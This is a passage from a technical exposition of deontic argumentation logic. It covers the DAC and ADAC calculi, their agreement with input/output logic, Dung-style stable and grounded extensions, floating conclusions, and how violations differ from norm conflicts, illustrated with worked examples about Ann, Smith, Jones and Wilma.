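Line 1 is an ordinary argument for an obligation. R-C moves the opposite of an obligation to the left as a constraint, which leaves the right side empty. Line 2 therefore records that three things cannot all hold together: Ann borrowed the book, borrowers must return their books, and Ann will not return this one. It doesn't indicate which of the three to give up. R-N then moves the norm to the right and negates it, leaving on the left the reason why the norm cannot be applied.

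In ordinary logic, one could resolve the conflict in line 2 by giving up any of the three. R-N applies only to norms, so facts and constraints are never given up. This suits a reasoner whose facts are reliable, but it makes the results sensitive to which constraints are encoded. If someone enters (¬r)ᶜ because returning the book would be inconvenient, the calculus derives the same argument against the norm as it does after the fire.

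Where a clash involves several norms, R-N can move any one of them. In Smith's case, the two norms combine as follows. (Detach strictly gives ⊤ᶠ as an extra reason in the first two lines, which Cut removes because ⊤ is always true.)

1. (⊤, r) ⇒ rᵒ: Smith ought to return the weapon.
2. (⊤, p) ⇒ pᵒ: Smith ought to prevent the crime.
3. rᵒ, pᵒ ⇒ (r ∧ p)ᵒ, by Ax.
4. (⊤, r), (⊤, p) ⇒ (r ∧ p)ᵒ, from lines 1, 2 and 3 by two uses of Cut.
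5. (⊤, r), (⊤, p), (¬(r ∧ p))ᶜ ⇒, from line 4 by R-C.
6. (⊤, p), (¬(r ∧ p))ᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, r), from line 5 by R-N.

Moving the other norm in the last step gives the opposite argument, (⊤, r), (¬(r ∧ p))ᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, p).

An argument can attack a norm even if what the norm requires conflicts with nothing. Suppose Ann must hold a meeting (m), anyone who holds a meeting must take notes (n), and a confidentiality rule forbids notes. The norms are (⊤, m), (m, n) and (⊤, ¬n). Together they both require and forbid notes, so R-N can move any one of them into the conclusion and negate it. One result is (m, n), (⊤, ¬n) ⇒ ¬(⊤, m), in which the ban on notes, combined with the duty to take them at meetings, counts against the duty to hold the meeting.

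Van Berkel and Strasser discuss a case of this form and accept the result, which agrees with constrained input/output (I/O) logic. They contrast it with ASPIC+, a general framework for building arguments from rules, where the duty to hold the meeting would go unchallenged. The I/O result is defensible, since cancelling the meeting is one way to respect the other two norms. But most people in Ann's position would hold the meeting and deal with the notes afterwards.

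### Two derivations for Jones

Jones's norms are (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t). The argument that she should tell her neighbours chains the first two:

1. ⊤ᶠ, (⊤, h) ⇒ hᵒ, by Detach.
2. hᶠ, (h, t) ⇒ tᵒ, by Detach.
3. hᵒ, (h, t) ⇒ tᵒ, from line 2 by L-CT.
4. ⊤ᶠ, (⊤, h), (h, t) ⇒ tᵒ, from lines 1 and 3 by Cut.
5. (⊤, h), (h, t) ⇒ tᵒ, from line 4 by Cut with ⇒ ⊤ᶠ.

Line 2 covers the case where Jones goes to help, but she does not go. L-CT makes the line relevant to her by replacing the fact that she goes with the obligation to go, which line 1 provides. In the last line, Jones should say she is coming because she has a duty to help, and helpers have to say they are coming.

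The argument against the norm to help is as short as the one about Ann's book:

1. ⊤ᶠ, (⊤, h) ⇒ hᵒ, by Detach.
2. ⊤ᶠ, (¬h)ᶜ, (⊤, h) ⇒, from line 1 by R-C.
3. ⊤ᶠ, (¬h)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h), from line 2 by R-N.
4. (¬h)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h), from line 3 by Cut with ⇒ ⊤ᶠ.

The conclusion depends on (¬h)ᶜ, and the fact (¬h)ᶠ would not have been enough. Normally, a fact doesn't clash with an obligation that has the opposite content, which is how the calculus allows for violations. Throughput (TP) changes this by turning (¬h)ᶠ into (¬h)ᵒ, which does clash with hᵒ. In a calculus with TP, the mere fact that Jones stays at home is therefore a reason against applying the norm she is breaking. This is another reason to leave TP out when the output is supposed to be a list of duties.

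Without the constraint and without TP, Jones's norms still clash among themselves. The argument above gives tᵒ, and Detach gives (¬h)ᶠ, (¬h, ¬t) ⇒ (¬t)ᵒ. Ax supplies tᵒ, (¬t)ᵒ ⇒, and Cut collects the reasons:

(¬h)ᶠ, (⊤, h), (h, t), (¬h, ¬t) ⇒

R-N can now produce three inapplicability arguments, one against each norm. They correspond to the three maximal consistent families in Jones's case without constraints. Each argument contains the fact and the two norms that exclude the third.

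### Norms that cannot apply together

R-N always singles out one norm, even when the reasons give no ground for choosing that one. *Defeasible Normative Reasoning* (Arieli, van Berkel and Straßer, 2024) generalises it to a rule called R-NS, which can move any non-empty set of norms N′ to the right of ⇒ at once. From X, N′ ⇒, it yields X ⇒ ¬N′, meaning that the norms in N′ cannot all be applied together. If N′ contains only one norm, R-NS is the same as R-N.

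Their example is Wilma, who has registered for two conferences (g₁ and g₂) and ought to attend any conference she registers for. The norms are (g₁, s₁) and (g₂, s₂), where s₁ and s₂ stand for attending. The organisers then announce that both conferences will take place on the same day, far apart, which gives the constraint (¬(s₁ ∧ s₂))ᶜ. Detach, Ax, Cut and R-C produce a clash, as they did for Smith:

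g₁ᶠ, g₂ᶠ, (¬(s₁ ∧ s₂))ᶜ, (g₁, s₁), (g₂, s₂) ⇒

From here R-NS can derive any of these:

- g₁ᶠ, g₂ᶠ, (¬(s₁ ∧ s₂))ᶜ, (g₁, s₁) ⇒ ¬(g₂, s₂)
- g₁ᶠ, g₂ᶠ, (¬(s₁ ∧ s₂))ᶜ, (g₂, s₂) ⇒ ¬(g₁, s₁)
- g₁ᶠ, g₂ᶠ, (¬(s₁ ∧ s₂))ᶜ ⇒ ¬{(g₁, s₁), (g₂, s₂)}

The 2022 calculus could derive only the first two. Its language could negate only single norms, so it could not express the third conclusion. Applying R-N twice could not achieve the same effect, because the rule requires an empty right side and the first application fills it. One of the norms therefore had to remain on the left as a reason against the other.

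That matters because an argument can be attacked only through the norms it uses. Each of the first two arguments uses a norm that the other rules out. The third uses only facts and a constraint, so it cannot be attacked. It does not settle which conference Wilma should skip, but it does establish that the two norms cannot both be applied.

Wilma has also promised her supervisor (q) to attend at least one of the conferences, which adds the norm (q, s₁ ∨ s₂). She can easily keep this promise. But Ax allows irrelevant reasons into the derivation, so the calculus also derives an argument that uses both conference norms to conclude ¬(q, s₁ ∨ s₂). With only the old rule, the direct counterarguments are the first two above. These attack each other, so a cautious reasoner could not rely on either and would have to leave the promise in doubt. The third argument solves this because it attacks any argument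 that uses both conference norms.

It also prevents contradictory duties from justifying arbitrary ones. If Ax brings in classical logic, Jones's tᵒ and (¬t)ᵒ still yield an argument that she ought to burn down her neighbours' house. But that argument needs all three of her norms as reasons, and they appear on its left-hand side. R-NS yields (¬h)ᶠ ⇒ ¬{(⊤, h), (h, t), (¬h, ¬t)}, which attacks that argument and cannot itself be attacked.

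Wilma's university also requires anyone attending a conference to apply for funding (x), which adds the norms (s₁, x) and (s₂, x). One could argue that she must apply because she ought to attend the first conference, but that argument depends on a disputed norm. The promise provides a safer route:

1. s₁ᶠ, (s₁, x) ⇒ xᵒ, by Detach.
2. s₂ᶠ, (s₂, x) ⇒ xᵒ, by Detach.
3. (s₁ ∨ s₂)ᶠ, (s₁, x), (s₂, x) ⇒ xᵒ, from lines 1 and 2 by L-OR.
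4. (s₁ ∨ s₂)ᵒ, (s₁, x), (s₂, x) ⇒ xᵒ, from line 3 by L-CT.
5. qᶠ, (q, s₁ ∨ s₂) ⇒ (s₁ ∨ s₂)ᵒ, by Detach.
6. qᶠ, (q, s₁ ∨ s₂), (s₁, x), (s₂, x) ⇒ xᵒ, from lines 5 and 4 by Cut.

Wilma can start the funding application before deciding which conference to attend. The derivation requires both optional rules. Without L-OR, each argument for applying depends on one specific conference.

Arieli and colleagues also make Taut compulsory, which reduces the sixteen calculi to eight, and add annotations that record whether a reasoner has accepted or rejected each sequent.

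### Inapplicability as a premise

Once inapplicability is a statement in the language, further rules can use it. Van Berkel suggests a rule for permission, under which reasons why the norm (a, ¬b) is inapplicable also support a permission to do b when a holds. This fits exceptions well. For example, if a norm forbids drivers to use the left lane but doesn't apply while they overtake, they may use that lane when overtaking.

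The suggested permission rule fits violations badly because, as it stands, it can't distinguish a norm that makes an exception from a norm that someone has broken. For example, the cottage rule (⊤, ¬d) forbids dogs, but suppose an owner already has one. With dᶜ as a constraint, the calculus derives dᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, ¬d), and the suggested rule would then permit the dog because it is already there. Van Berkel leaves open whether the rule captures permission in constrained input/output logic.

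Other extensions add more kinds of norm or conflict. *Arguing About Choosing a Normative System* (van Berkel et al.) adapts the calculus to cases that involve the laws of several countries, such as an inheritance dispute. *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2025) presents a deontic conflict calculus that covers violations, exceptions and dilemmas together.

### Agreement with input/output logic

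Although DAC looks quite different from input/output logic, Van Berkel and Strasser prove that the two derive the same obligations when their optional rules match. Taut corresponds to T, TP to ID, L-CT to chaining and L-OR to reasoning by cases. With matching rules, DAC derives an argument for xᵒ from given facts and norms exactly when input/output logic derives the obligation x from them.

Induction on the length of the derivation shows that whenever the rules of input/output logic derive a pair (a, x) from some norms, DAC has an argument from aᶠ and those norms to xᵒ. If (a, x) is one of the given norms, Detach provides the argument directly. Otherwise, the last step of the derivation applied a rule to get (a, x), and by the induction hypothesis the claim holds for the pairs that the rule used.

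Suppose the last step was chaining, which combined (a, s) and (a ∧ s, x) into (a, x), and that the first pair came from the set of norms N₁ and the second from N₂. For example, a could mean that Ann borrowed a book, s that she returns it, and x that she signs the register.

1. aᶠ, N₁ ⇒ sᵒ, by assumption.
2. (a ∧ s)ᶠ, N₂ ⇒ xᵒ, by assumption.
3. aᶠ, sᶠ ⇒ (a ∧ s)ᶠ, by Ax.
4. aᶠ, sᶠ, N₂ ⇒ xᵒ, from lines 3 and 2 by Cut.
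5. aᶠ, sᵒ, N₂ ⇒ xᵒ, from line 4 by L-CT.
6. aᶠ, N₁, N₂ ⇒ xᵒ, from lines 1 and 5 by Cut.

Line 5 requires N₂ to contain a norm. If N₂ is empty, the second pair came from logic alone and the proof needs a different argument. In a calculus without TP, only tautologies are obligatory when there are no norms, so x is a tautology. Ax then gives sᵒ ⇒ xᵒ, and Cut combines this with line 1. With TP, x follows from a and s together, so one can turn aᶠ into aᵒ and reason among the obligations.

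In the other direction, L-CT puts obligations on the left partway through a derivation, but input/output logic does not allow obligations as inputs. Van Berkel solves this by treating each such obligation sᵒ as an unconditional norm (⊤, s). The finished argument has no obligations on the left, so none of these extra norms remain.

R-C and R-N play no part in this theorem because neither can produce an argument for an obligation. The theorem therefore establishes agreement with unconstrained input/output logic, in which Jones ought both to tell and not to tell. Only the inapplicability arguments and their attacks on the other arguments introduce constraints.

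The theorem also doesn't provide an efficient way to find the arguments. To use Cut, a program searching backwards from a conclusion has to guess the intermediate step from infinitely many candidates. Logicians usually try to prove that a calculus doesn't need Cut. Van Berkel notes that DAC still relies on it, and leaves open which extensions could avoid it.

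## Deciding which arguments stand

DAC derives an argument for each of Smith's duties and an argument against each of the norms behind them. A reasoner then has to work out which of these arguments it can accept together. Van Berkel and Strasser do this with a method that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, which represents arguments as points in a graph and attacks as arrows between them. The method selects sets of arguments based only on the arrows.

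### Graphs and extensions

The graph for a knowledge base contains every argument that the calculus can derive from reasons in that knowledge base. For example, DAC can derive that Jones ought to tell her neighbours if she goes to help, but this argument is not in her graph because "Jones goes" is not among the facts. An arrow runs from one argument to another if the conclusion of the first is that a norm used in the second is inapplicable.

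An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together. Dung's definitions offer several ways of choosing one:

- A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all of its own arguments.
- A set is complete if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
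- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.
- A set is stable if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

To build the grounded extension, one starts with the arguments that have no attackers, adds the arguments that these defend, and continues until nothing is left to add. This commits the reasoner to as little as possible. A stable extension leaves no argument undecided, because each one is either in the set or attacked by a member of it. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, but it may have several stable extensions or none. For example, a graph whose only argument attacks itself has no stable extension.

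The two methods agree in Jones's case. Van Berkel and Strasser draw four arguments for her. Only the argument against the norm to help and the argument that she ought not to tell have no attackers. These two form both the grounded extension and the only stable extension.

### Smith's two extensions

Van Berkel and Strasser draw six arguments about Smith, who has a norm to return the weapon (⊤, r) and a norm to prevent the crime (⊤, p) but cannot do both. These six are enough to show the conflict. The full graph is infinite because it also contains arguments for conclusions such as "Smith ought to return the weapon or go for a walk".

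| Argument | Reasons | Conclusion | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | (⊤, r) | rᵒ | P3 |
| R2 | (⊤, r) | (r ∨ p)ᵒ | P3 |
| R3 | (⊤, r), (¬(r ∧ p))ᶜ | ¬(⊤, p) | P3 |
| P1 | (⊤, p) | pᵒ | R3 |
| P2 | (⊤, p) | (r ∨ p)ᵒ | R3 |
| P3 | (⊤, p), (¬(r ∧ p))ᶜ | ¬(⊤, r) | R3 |

The set {R1, P1} contains both duties. It is conflict-free because neither argument concludes anything about a norm, so neither can attack the other. But the set isn't admissible, because P3 attacks R1 and nothing in the set attacks P3. The method therefore stops Smith from accepting two duties that exclude each other.

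Adding R3 to R1 gives an admissible set, since R3 attacks P3. The set is not stable, because R2 is outside it and nothing in it attacks R2. The only stable extensions are {R1, R2, R3}, in which Smith returns the weapon, and {P1, P2, P3}, in which Smith prevents the crime. The grounded extension contains none of the six arguments, because it is built up from unattacked arguments and each of the six has an attacker.

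### Why the extensions match the maximal families

Smith's two stable extensions correspond to the two maximal consistent families of norms in constrained input/output logic, one for each norm. Van Berkel and Strasser prove in their second adequacy theorem that this correspondence always holds. All the arguments that use only norms from a given maximal family together form a stable extension, and every stable extension comes from some maximal family in this way.

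The proof relies on the rules R-C and R-N, which turn a clash with the constraints into an argument against a norm. Take a maximal family M and the set of all arguments that use only norms from M. If this set is not conflict-free, one of its arguments concludes that some norm n in M is inapplicable. R-N also works in reverse, so the reasons of that argument clash with n. All the norms in the clash belong to M, so M produces an obligation that contradicts the constraints, which is impossible because M is consistent with them.

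The set must also attack every argument outside it. Each outside argument uses at least one norm n that is not in M. Since M is maximal, adding n to it would produce an obligation that contradicts the constraints. R-C turns this into a clash, and R-N moves n to the other side, leaving an argument against n that uses only norms from M. This argument is in the set and attacks the outside argument.

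For the other direction, take a stable extension E, and let M contain the norms that no argument in E rules out. If an argument uses only norms from M, nothing in E attacks it, so it must belong to E. If it uses any other norm, something in E attacks it, so it can't belong to E. Therefore E contains exactly the arguments that use only norms from M. Similar reasoning with R-C and R-N shows that M is consistent with the constraints and that no other norm can be added to M without losing that consistency.

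The theorem also implies that the graph has at least one stable extension if the facts and constraints are consistent with each other, because a finite set of norms then has at least one maximal family.

### Floating conclusions

With two extensions, a reasoner needs a policy for deciding what Smith ought to do. The credulous and sceptical policies for families also apply to stable extensions, with an obligation needing an argument in at least one extension under the credulous policy and in every extension under the sceptical one. Van Berkel and Strasser add a stricter sceptical policy, which requires the same argument to appear in every extension.

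| Obligation | Credulous | Sceptical | Strictly sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the weapon | Yes | No | No |
| Prevent the crime | Yes | No | No |
| Do both | No | No | No |
| Do one or the other | Yes | Yes | No |

The two sceptical policies give different results for the last row. One extension supports "return the weapon or prevent the crime" with R2 and the other supports it with P2, but these arguments rely on norms that exclude each other. Makinson and Karl Schlechta called this kind of result a floating conclusion.

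The case for accepting floating conclusions is that if one of the two extensions is right, the conclusion is true whichever one it is. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, points out that this reasoning depends on the assumption that one of the extensions must be right, and argues that a sceptic need not assume it.

In Horty's main example, someone's parents are both about to die, each leaving half a million dollars, and the person's brother and sister each send a letter about the inheritance. The brother writes that he will get their father's money and the recipient will get their mother's. The sister writes that she will get their mother's money and the recipient will get their father's. Both siblings are extremely reliable, and according to either letter the recipient will inherit half a million dollars. Horty still thinks it is reasonable for the recipient not to put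 down a large deposit on a yacht. At least one sibling must be wrong, so it is easy to imagine that both are, and then the recipient might inherit nothing.

Horty asks unconvinced readers to imagine that only the brother had written. If the sister's letter then arrived and made you any less confident of inheriting the money, a floating conclusion is less secure than one with a single unopposed argument. This seems right to me about testimony, but it doesn't settle how much security an agent needs before it acts. Horty discusses the objection that the answer depends on the stakes, since many people would risk a deposit of one dollar. Horty replies that a logic would then have to grade conclusions by how well the premises support them, instead of dividing them into those that follow and those that don't.

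In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, Prakken replies that Horty's examples contain unstated information. Suppose two spies report that the enemy has retreated but disagree about which route the main force took. Prakken agrees with Horty that the commander should not rely on their shared claim, because, he argues, sources who contradict each other give us a reason to doubt both. Adding this reason to the knowledge base blocks both reports, so the retreat no longer follows as a floating conclusion.

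Other floating conclusions seem harmless. One of Prakken's examples is Brygt Rykkje, who was born in the Netherlands but has a Norwegian name. He is probably either Dutch or Norwegian, and in both cases he probably likes ice skating. In another example, a judge is presented with two interpretations of a legal norm. If the defendant has committed a tort under both, Prakken sees no reason for the judge to choose between them.

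Prakken's solution depends heavily on how someone encodes the case. Horty had already considered a similar proposal, which splits each sibling's letter into two claims so that one extension leaves the recipient with nothing. Horty called this "wishful formalization", because it adjusts the input until the logic gives the desired answer. Prakken accepts that the choice of encoding must follow general principles, such as the one about sources who contradict each other.

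Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, compare ten examples and conclude that a reasoner should accept floating conclusions by default. They judge the conclusion acceptable in four examples and unacceptable in six. They based these judgments on informal questions to people, mostly academics, so the split is weak evidence of what people in general would think.

They give two reasons for departing from the default. The conflict may discredit the sources, as with the spies, or a compromise may be possible. For example, Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her spouse works in Alexandria, Virginia. People tend to live where they work and where their spouse lives, which suggests that Carol lives in one of the two towns. But she could easily live in Washington, between them. If the cities were Vancouver and Toronto, the distance would rule out living in between,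 and the floating conclusion would be acceptable.

Neither reason seems to apply to Smith. The two norms conflict because of the circumstances, which gives us no reason to doubt that people should return what they borrow or that they should prevent crimes. Smith could also sell the weapon to the colleague's accomplice, but this would neither return it nor prevent the crime, so it is hardly a compromise between the norms. I would therefore accept that Smith ought to do at least one of the two things.

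The answer may be different when the norms are orders from people who disagree about the facts. Suppose two doctors each order a care robot to give a patient a different drug, and the patient can't safely take both. "Give one drug or the other" is a floating conclusion. If the orders depend on conflicting diagnoses, both diagnoses may be wrong, so the robot should ask before giving anything.

### Accepting and rejecting arguments within a proof

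Arieli and colleagues choose to block floating conclusions when reasoning about norms, because the remaining conclusions are uncontroversial and give a firm basis for decisions. Their annotated calculus, ADAC, builds this policy into the proofs. With DAC, one derives the arguments first and analyses the graph afterwards, whereas an ADAC proof also records whether each argument stands.

Every argument in an ADAC proof has one of three marks. "Introduced" means that the proof has derived the argument but has not yet settled its status. The other marks are "accepted" and "rejected". Three rules change an introduced argument's mark:

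| Rule | Condition | New mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acpt-1 | The argument has no attackers | Accepted |
| Acpt-2 | The argument has attackers, and all of them are marked as rejected | Accepted |
| Rjct | At least one of its attackers is marked as accepted | Rejected |

"Attackers" here means every attacker that the calculus can derive from the knowledge base, including those that do not appear in the proof. This makes acceptance final, because no later step can produce an attacker that the rules did not cover, but it also makes the rules laborious to apply. In Wilma's case, the knowledge base has three facts, five norms and one constraint, so an attacker might come from any of 512 possible sets of reasons.

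The following steps show that Wilma's promise (q) to attend at least one of her two clashing conferences stands. As before, g₁ and g₂ are her registrations, and s₁ and s₂ stand for attending:

| Step | Argument | Mark | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁ᶠ, g₂ᶠ, (¬(s₁ ∧ s₂))ᶜ ⇒ ¬{(g₁, s₁), (g₂, s₂)} | Introduced | R-NS |
| 2 | The argument in step 1 | Accepted | Acpt-1 |
| 3 | g₁ᶠ, g₂ᶠ, qᶠ, (¬(s₁ ∧ s₂))ᶜ, (g₁, s₁), (g₂, s₂) ⇒ ¬(q, s₁ ∨ s₂) | Introduced | R-NS |
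| 4 | The argument in step 3 | Rejected | Rjct, using step 2 |
| 5 | qᶠ, (q, s₁ ∨ s₂) ⇒ (s₁ ∨ s₂)ᵒ | Introduced | Detach |
| 6 | The argument in step 5 | Accepted | Acpt-2 |

Acpt-1 applies in step 2 because the argument there uses no norms. Once accepted, that argument defeats the one in step 3, which uses both conference norms.

Step 6 requires rejecting every argument that attacks the promise, not only the one in step 3. The others fail for the same reason, because the promise is compatible with either conference norm on its own, so any argument against it has to use both.

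When one of the other rules combines arguments, the result takes the weakest of their marks. From weakest to strongest, the marks are rejected, introduced and accepted. R-NS instead resets the mark to introduced, unless the sequent it starts from is already accepted. For example, Wilma's two conference norms clash with the constraint, and the proof can reject the sequent that records this clash, because that sequent uses both norms. R-NS derives the argument in step 1 from the same sequent, so if the rejected mark carried over, the proof would reject an argument that has no attackers.

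The argument that Wilma ought to attend the first conference keeps the status "introduced". The argument that attacks it relies on the norm about the second conference, and the argument against that norm relies on the norm about the first. Neither attacking argument can be accepted until the other is rejected, so the proof leaves both undecided.

An undecided argument can still prevent another from being accepted. Prakken uses an example about Dixon to show why this is desirable. As a Quaker, Dixon is probably a pacifist, and so probably has no gun. As a Republican, he is probably not a pacifist. He also lives in Chicago, which is a weaker reason to think he has a gun. A reasoner that discarded both arguments about pacifism as soon as they conflicted would conclude that Dixon has a gun, because nothing would be left to oppose that conclusion. Prakken criticizes one of Horty's approaches for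 this fault and notes that the grounded extension avoids it.

Wilma's funding application illustrates a drawback of blocking floating conclusions. If the calculus includes L-OR and L-CT, ADAC accepts that Wilma must apply, because the argument can start from her promise. If she had promised nothing, each stable extension would still contain an argument for applying, but one would depend on the first conference and the other on the second. The duty would then be a floating conclusion, and ADAC would not accept it.

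This result is defensible, since without the promise Wilma might skip both conferences and need no money. But a cautious reasoner also leaves Smith with no duty to do either thing. A designer who wants an agent in Smith's position to do at least one of them could add the norm (⊤, r ∨ p), which has the same role as Wilma's promise. ADAC would accept the resulting duty because the new norm is consistent with both of Smith's other norms.

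Arieli and colleagues prove that ADAC agrees with the two other ways of working out obligations. For any obligation x, these three statements are equivalent:

- ADAC derives an accepted argument for x.
- The grounded extension contains an argument for x.
- x follows from the norms that belong to every maximal consistent family.

In the systems with chaining, Wilma has two maximal families of norms. Both contain the promise and the two norms about funding, and each adds the norm for a different conference. A cautious reasoner can use only the three shared norms. They yield a duty to attend one conference or the other and, if the system also reasons by cases, a duty to apply for funding.

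The third condition is stricter than requiring every family to yield x. Both of Smith's families yield "return the weapon or prevent the crime", but they have no norms in common, so only tautologies follow. The second adequacy theorem shows that the strictly sceptical policy gives the same results. An argument appears in every stable extension exactly when all its norms belong to every maximal family.

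ADAC covers only this cautious kind of reasoning. Van Berkel describes an earlier version that also covers credulous reasoning. That version marks arguments as eliminated, and a later step in the proof can reinstate them.

### Explaining a duty despite a norm against it

Someone given an instruction by one of these systems may want to know why it holds despite a conflicting norm. Van Berkel distinguishes between justifying a conclusion, which shows that it is correct, and explaining it, which should also help someone understand why. A derivation is enough to justify a conclusion, but it may contain irrelevant steps, and someone who has not studied proof theory may not be able to follow it.

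A stable extension contains the arguments needed for an explanation, but also many that are irrelevant to it. To select the relevant ones, van Berkel and Strasser use related admissibility, which Xiuyi Fan and Francesca Toni introduced in 2015. The argument to be explained is called the topic. An argument defends the topic if it attacks one of the topic's attackers, or if it defends another argument that defends the topic. Every argument also counts as defending itself. A set is related admissible if it is admissible, contains the topic, and contains only arguments that defend the topic.

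Suppose someone asks why Smith ought to prevent the crime despite the norm to return the weapon. The topic is P1, and the set {P1, P3} is related admissible. R3 is the only one of the six arguments that attacks P1, and P3 attacks R3. P2 is in the same stable extension, but the explanation omits it because it attacks nothing and so defends only itself. In words, the answer is that there is a norm to prevent crime, and the only objection relies on the norm to return the weapon. That norm is inapplicable because Smith ought to prevent the crime and can't do both.

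Unlike a maximal family, this answer includes the reason for setting the other norm aside. However, the set {R1, R3} explains equally well why Smith ought to return the weapon. Van Berkel acknowledges this and concludes that the case remains a dilemma. The explanation is also somewhat circular, because P3 uses the norm to prevent crime as a reason for setting the other norm aside. It shows that preventing the crime is defensible, but explaining why it is the better choice would require a ranking of the norms.

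Explanations work better when the defence does not depend on a disputed norm. If someone asks why Wilma must attend at least one conference despite the clash, the answer combines the argument from her promise with the argument that the two conference norms can't both apply. The second argument uses only facts and a constraint, so nobody can use the same method to defend the opposite view.

Van Berkel's rule against superfluous reasons makes the graph smaller, and van Berkel proves that the graph's stable extensions still match the maximal families. Another option is to keep the arguments that the rule would remove and let simpler ones attack them. A system could then point out in a conversation that part of someone's objection is irrelevant. Van Berkel conjectures that the match would still hold with this change, but does not prove it.

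Van Berkel and Strasser report no tests of these explanations on people, so it is unclear how much the explanations would help someone who wanted to know why a car did not make way. They plan to adapt the method to dialogues, where a system could take into account what the person asking already knows.

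## Representing a violation and what is owed after it

DAC uses the same expression, ¬(a, b), for every norm that cannot be applied. If Ann has not returned her library book by the due date, she may have kept it out of laziness, she may have lost it in a fire, or she may be a staff member exempt from due dates. If someone encodes the unreturned book as a constraint, the calculus derives in all three cases that the norm to return the book cannot be applied.

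This affects what Ann owes afterwards. Under a norm such as (¬r, y), a borrower who does not return a book (¬r) must pay a fine (y), whatever the reason. DAC therefore correctly derives the fine for the lazy borrower, but wrongly derives it for the exempt member of staff too. To derive the fine only when it is owed, a reasoner must distinguish cases where the norm to return the book was broken from cases where it never applied.

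### Recovering the lost duty

In Jones's case, the duty to help disappears once her failure to go (¬h) becomes a constraint. The simplest way to recover it is to derive her obligations from her three norms, (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t), with no facts or constraints. The first norm yields h, and chaining it with the second yields t. The third norm does not apply because ¬h is neither a fact nor an obligation. The output is consistent, so the only maximal family contains all three norms, and Jones ought to help and to tell her neighbours.

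The next step is to compare this output with the facts. Helping is obligatory and Jones does not help, so she has violated a norm. Van Berkel and Strasser do not describe this check, but their definitions support it.

The check works only if ¬h is removed from the facts as well as from the constraints:

| Facts | Constraints | What a sceptical reasoner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Jones ought to help and to tell |
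| ¬h | None | Jones ought to help or not to tell |
| ¬h | ¬h | Jones ought not to tell |

In the second row, only a credulous reasoner accepts the duty to help, because chaining makes Jones's three norms conflict. Without chaining, the duty still holds and the breach is easy to find, but the pragmatic oddity returns.

Starting from no facts is too crude for most cases. Ann's duty to return a book depends on her having borrowed it, so one has to keep that fact and remove only the fact that she has not returned it.

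The comparison can also produce too many violations. *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2018) repeats an example from the philosopher John Broome. You ought to exercise hard every day, and if you exercise hard every day, you ought to eat heartily. Chaining these norms makes both actions obligatory even when no facts are given, so if you don't exercise and eat lightly, you appear to have violated two duties. But the duty to eat heartily seems to lapse if you don't exercise.

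One remedy is to settle the duties in the order in which they depend on each other. For Jones, this takes two steps:

1. Remove ¬h from the facts. Helping is then obligatory, so staying at home is a violation.
2. Restore ¬h, both as a fact and as a constraint. Not telling is now obligatory, so telling the neighbours would be a second violation, and keeping quiet is not.

The same procedure finds only one violation in Broome's example, because the duty to eat heartily no longer applies once the lack of exercise is a constraint. However, someone has to choose the order, and a large set of norms that depend on each other in several directions may have no obvious starting point.

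### Reading the attackers

The argument graph may also help distinguish violations from conflicts between norms. The argument against Jones's norm to help, (¬h)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h), has no norm among its reasons, whereas the argument against Smith's norm to return the weapon relies on the norm to prevent the crime. This difference suggests a test, though van Berkel and Strasser do not propose it. If an accepted argument rules out a norm without relying on any other norm, the agent has probably broken the norm or cannot obey it. If every accepted argument against the norm relies on another norm, the norms probably conflict.

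The table applies the test to five cases. In it, s means that Ann signs the register, which anyone who returns a book must do, and f means that there is a fence around the cottage, which the general rule forbids.

| Case | Argument against the norm | Result of the test | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones stays at home | (¬h)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h) | Violation or impossibility | Yes, a violation |
| Ann's book burns | bᶠ, (¬r)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(b, r) | Violation or impossibility | Yes, an impossibility |
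| Smith has the weapon | (⊤, p), (¬(r ∧ p))ᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, r) | Conflict | Yes |
| Ann refuses to sign | bᶠ, (b, r), (¬s)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(r, s) | Conflict | No, a violation |
| A fence stands near a cliff | fᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, ¬f) | Violation or impossibility | No, an exception |

The fourth case fails because Ann's duty to sign depends on her duty to return the book. Any argument against one of these norms has to include the other, although the two are compatible.

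The last case is the more serious failure, since the test does not distinguish an exception from a violation. The cottage rules require a fence near a cliff, so the owner has done nothing wrong. With n for "the cottage is near a cliff", the graph also contains the argument nᶠ, (n, f) ⇒ ¬(⊤, ¬f), which uses the norm that creates the exception. This additional argument is not enough to identify exceptions, because Jones's graph contains a similar one, (¬h)ᶠ, (h, t), (¬h, ¬t) ⇒ ¬(⊤, h), and both belong to the stable extension. In both cases, one accepted argument against the norm uses only a constraint and another uses other norms.

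Removing facts works better here. If we keep the cliff and remove the fence, the norms (⊤, ¬f) and (n, f) conflict, so a sceptical reasoner accepts neither duty and finds no violation. But this treats the owner's situation as a dilemma, although the rule about cliffs was plainly meant to prevail.

### Requirements for arguing about violations

Pigozzi and van der Torre give five requirements for any system that argues about norms:

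- It must distinguish what is the case from what ought to be the case, so that it can represent a violation as a conflict between the two.
- It must represent what follows from a violation, such as a sanction or a repair, without becoming inconsistent.
- It must be able to reason about dilemmas.
- It must be able to resolve conflicts by a hierarchy of norms, based for example on who issued them or when.
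- It must distinguish regulative norms, which require or permit something, from constitutive norms, which define what something counts as. It must also represent permissions.

The last requirement matters for violations because whether an act breaks one norm often depends on how another norm classifies the act. For example, a university forbids plagiarism, and a constitutive norm determines that copying without credit counts as plagiarism. Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore build arguments from triples, each containing a brute fact, an institutional fact and an obligation or permission. For instance, a signature counts as a contract, which creates an obligation to pay.

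They distinguish the possible conflicts by where in the triples the opposition lies. Their examples come from the regulations of an imaginary university:

| Conflict | What is opposed | Example |
|---|---|---|
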